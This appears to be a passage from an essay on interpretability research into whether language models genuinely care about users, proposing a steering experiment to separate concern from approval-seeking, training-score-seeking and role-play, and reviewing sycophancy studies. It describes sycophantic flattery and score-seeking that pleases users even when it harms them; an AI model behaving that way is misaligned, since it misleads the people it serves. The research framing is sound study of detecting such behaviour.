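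A model's goals are harder to read than its beliefs. In one experiment that Chalmers describes, researchers trained a network to play the board game Othello and used probes to read the state of the board from its activations. They could check each reading against the real board. When they changed the network's representation of a square, its moves changed to suit the new position. Researchers have no comparable way to check a reading of a model's goals, except to some extent in models whose objectives researchers have planted.

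He is also cautious about a feature that Anthropic's researchers found in an earlier model, Claude 3 Sonnet, which is active when the model is sycophantic. People can flatter others without thinking about flattery, so the feature may indicate a trait of the model's behaviour rather than a goal of being sycophantic. The "loving" vector could likewise indicate a manner of speaking.

Chalmers's long-term aim is what he calls thought logging, a running record of a system's attitudes. An ideal log would also record reasons, meaning which attitudes led to which others. Without the reasons, we could not identify concern, as two invented logs show.

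| Acting from concern | Acting for approval |
|---|---|
| Goal: the user recovers | Goal: the user thinks well of me |
| Judgement: she will recover if she rests | Judgement: she will think well of me if she recovers |
| Goal: she rests | Goal: the user recovers |
| Action: advise rest | Judgement: she will recover if she rests |
| | Action: advise rest |

Both logs include the user's recovery as a goal, and both end with the same advice. Only the links between the entries show whether her recovery is an end or a means. Chalmers acknowledges that nobody has a complete theory for producing such a log from a model's activations, and he expects the research to take decades.

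He allows a thin sense of "goal", in which a thermostat has the goal of keeping a room at 70 degrees, so that he doesn't first have to decide whether AI systems have minds. In this sense, a model could have a user's welfare as its goal without feeling anything. But even a thermostat then has an ultimate goal, since it keeps the room warm for no further reason, and nobody would say it cares about the people inside. A model would come closer to what people mean by concern if it protected users' welfare by many different means, including in situations unlike those it was trained on.

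Other philosophers deny that a desire is an item inside the head. On dispositional accounts, wanting a friend to be well consists of tendencies to help when she is ill, to be pleased when she recovers, and to notice when she looks tired. On Daniel Dennett's related view, the "intentional stance", a system has desires if we can reliably predict its behaviour by attributing them to it. If a view of this kind is right, the desire itself can't be found among a model's activations, just as a car's reliability can't be found among its parts.

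A strict dispositionalist can still accept a model's internals as evidence of what it would do in situations that nobody has tested, just as a mechanic can predict from a worn brake pad that a car will fail. But the dispositionalist denies that two models could behave and react alike in every possible situation and yet have different motives. Critics reply with cases such as one that the philosopher Ned Block described in 1981, a machine that holds an intelligent conversation by looking up every reply in an impossibly large table. It is hard to believe that such a machine would want anything, even though it would say all the right things.

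This disagreement matters less for research on concern than it might seem. Researchers can test only a small fraction of possible situations, so even a dispositionalist would find internals useful for predicting behavior in the rest. Chalmers also ties desire closely to action, so on his view, too, a state that never affected any choice would not be a desire for the user's welfare.

Murray Shanahan and colleagues suggest thinking of a language model as playing a role. In Sofroniew and colleagues' summary of this view, the model is a simulator that maintains a distribution over possible characters. If this view is right, the model's internals may show how it plays a caring character, but not that the model cares. Similarly, an actress playing Cordelia needn't love the man who plays Lear, and a brain scan taken during the performance wouldn't show that she does. There may not even be a single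 character to study, since the model might play a caring character in one run of a conversation and a flatterer when the same conversation is run again.

An actress is an imperfect comparison for a language model playing the Assistant, because she has a life and motives of her own outside the theatre. The model may have nothing comparable, in which case the Assistant's goals would be its only goals.

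Researchers could partly test whether a model's concern for users is role-play. An actress playing a villain would stop the show if someone in the audience collapsed. Similarly, researchers could tell a model to play a callous character, then have the user mention the symptoms of a stroke. If the model stayed in character, its usual concern would look like part of a role that a single instruction could replace. If it broke character to tell the user to call an ambulance, something would have overridden the assigned role. A defender of the role-play view could still say that the model had only returned to its usual role.

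### Separating benefit from approval

A more direct experiment would independently vary what helps the user and what pleases her. Suppose a woman with a knee injury asks a model whether she should keep running. She hopes the answer is yes in half the conversations and no in the other half. The medical details, varied separately, imply that running would either strengthen the knee or slowly damage it. The damage should appear only years later, when she would no longer connect it with the advice. If she could make that connection, a model motivated by approval would also have a reason to protect her knee.

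Researchers would write many such sets of four conversations, on subjects other than knees as well, and average the model's activations *a* for each combination just before its reply. The direction for expected benefit would be

v_b = ½[a(help, hope) + a(help, dread)] − ½[a(harm, hope) + a(harm, dread)]

and the direction for expected pleasure would be

v_p = ½[a(help, hope) + a(harm, hope)] − ½[a(help, dread) + a(harm, dread)]

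Hope and dread appear equally often on both sides of the first subtraction, so their average contributions cancel out. The same is true of help and harm in the second.

The two directions may still overlap, in which case adding one would also change the reading along the other. To prevent this, researchers can scale v_p to length 1, call the result *u*, and remove the overlap:

v_b′ = v_b − (v_b · u)u

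Adding v_b′ changes the expected benefit and leaves the reading along *u* unchanged. Researchers would do the reverse to change only the expected pleasure. The size of each change should match the natural difference between the conversations, for the reasons Kumar and colleagues' results showed.

The researchers would then see whether the advice changed. In another version, a physiotherapist would pass on the advice as his own, so the woman could not thank or blame the model.

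| What drives the advice | Only expected benefit changes | Only expected pleasure changes | The model gets no credit or blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern for the user | Advice follows benefit | Little change | Advice still follows benefit |
| Wish for her approval | No change | Advice follows pleasure | Advice follows neither |
| Wish for a high training score | Advice follows benefit if the model expects scorers to reward it | Advice follows pleasure if the model expects scorers to reward it | No change if it still expects a score |
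| Playing a caring Assistant | As for concern | As for concern | As for concern |
| A fixed habit of cautious advice | No change | No change | No change |

In the third column, the prediction for concern is "little change" rather than "no change" because being pleased is part of being well. Someone who cared about the woman would give some weight to her dread of running, but not enough to let her ruin her knee.

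This is similar to the contingency test in animal learning, except that researchers could alter the expectation without altering anything the subject reads. To confirm that they had altered the expectation, they would need to ask the model, during steering, whether running would be good for the knee. If its answer changed but its advice did not, expected benefit would not determine the advice. If the advice changed but the answer did not, the vector would probably be affecting something else, such as tone.

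In one experiment that Chalmers describes, changing a model's belief also changed its advice. Researchers edited the model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But when the researchers started a sentence about Rome having a tower, the model did not complete it with the Eiffel Tower. Because a change may show up in some wordings and not others, a study of concern should test each change with several differently worded questions.

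The experiment would distinguish concern from approval-seeking quite well, but not from score-seeking or role-playing. To test for score-seeking, researchers could train copies of the model on documents stating that scorers prefer replies that please users. A score-seeking model should then start pleasing users even when that harms them. Testing for role-playing would need something like the test with the callous character.

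Nobody seems to have run the whole experiment, but studies of sycophancy have tried parts of it. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) found separate directions for agreeing with users who are wrong, agreeing with users who are right, and flattering them. Steering along one direction changed the corresponding behaviour without disrupting the others. This is encouraging because it suggests that a model can represent agreement and flattery separately, even though they usually occur together in a pleasant reply. However, the study used only simple linear methods, and its best evidence from realistic tests concerns agreement, not flattery.

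*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found a much less clean separation. Its steering direction captured agreement in general, so subtracting it could also stop the model from agreeing with users who were right. This side effect depended heavily on the prompt's framing and was worse when there was little sycophancy to remove. With a casual prompt, the model agreed sycophantically 93% of the time, and steering reduced its correct agreement on difficult facts by only 3%. With a neutral prompt, it was sycophantic 5% of the time, and the same steering reduced correct agreement by 30%.

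Both studies calculated their directions from differences between averages, so the conflict probably comes from the models, the prompts or the examples they compared. If the sycophantic examples all agree with the user and the others all disagree, the difference between their averages will reflect agreement as well as sycophancy. The four-way design avoids this mistake for benefit and pleasure, but researchers would still have to test the directions under several framings.

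How the experiment defines pleasing the user also matters. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) notes that experts disagree about which behaviours are sycophantic, but that unwarranted praise is among those they recognise most consistently. It finds that most such praise exaggerates the quality of the user's work. Requests for feedback on a manuscript or a business plan would therefore suit the experiment, especially if the user was about to spend her savings on the project.

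None of these studies has looked for a representation of the user's welfare. The closest thing they have examined is accuracy, which often serves people's interests but isn't the same as their welfare. If a widower asks whether he could have saved his wife by calling the doctor a day earlier, telling him that he could have may be accurate but do him no good.
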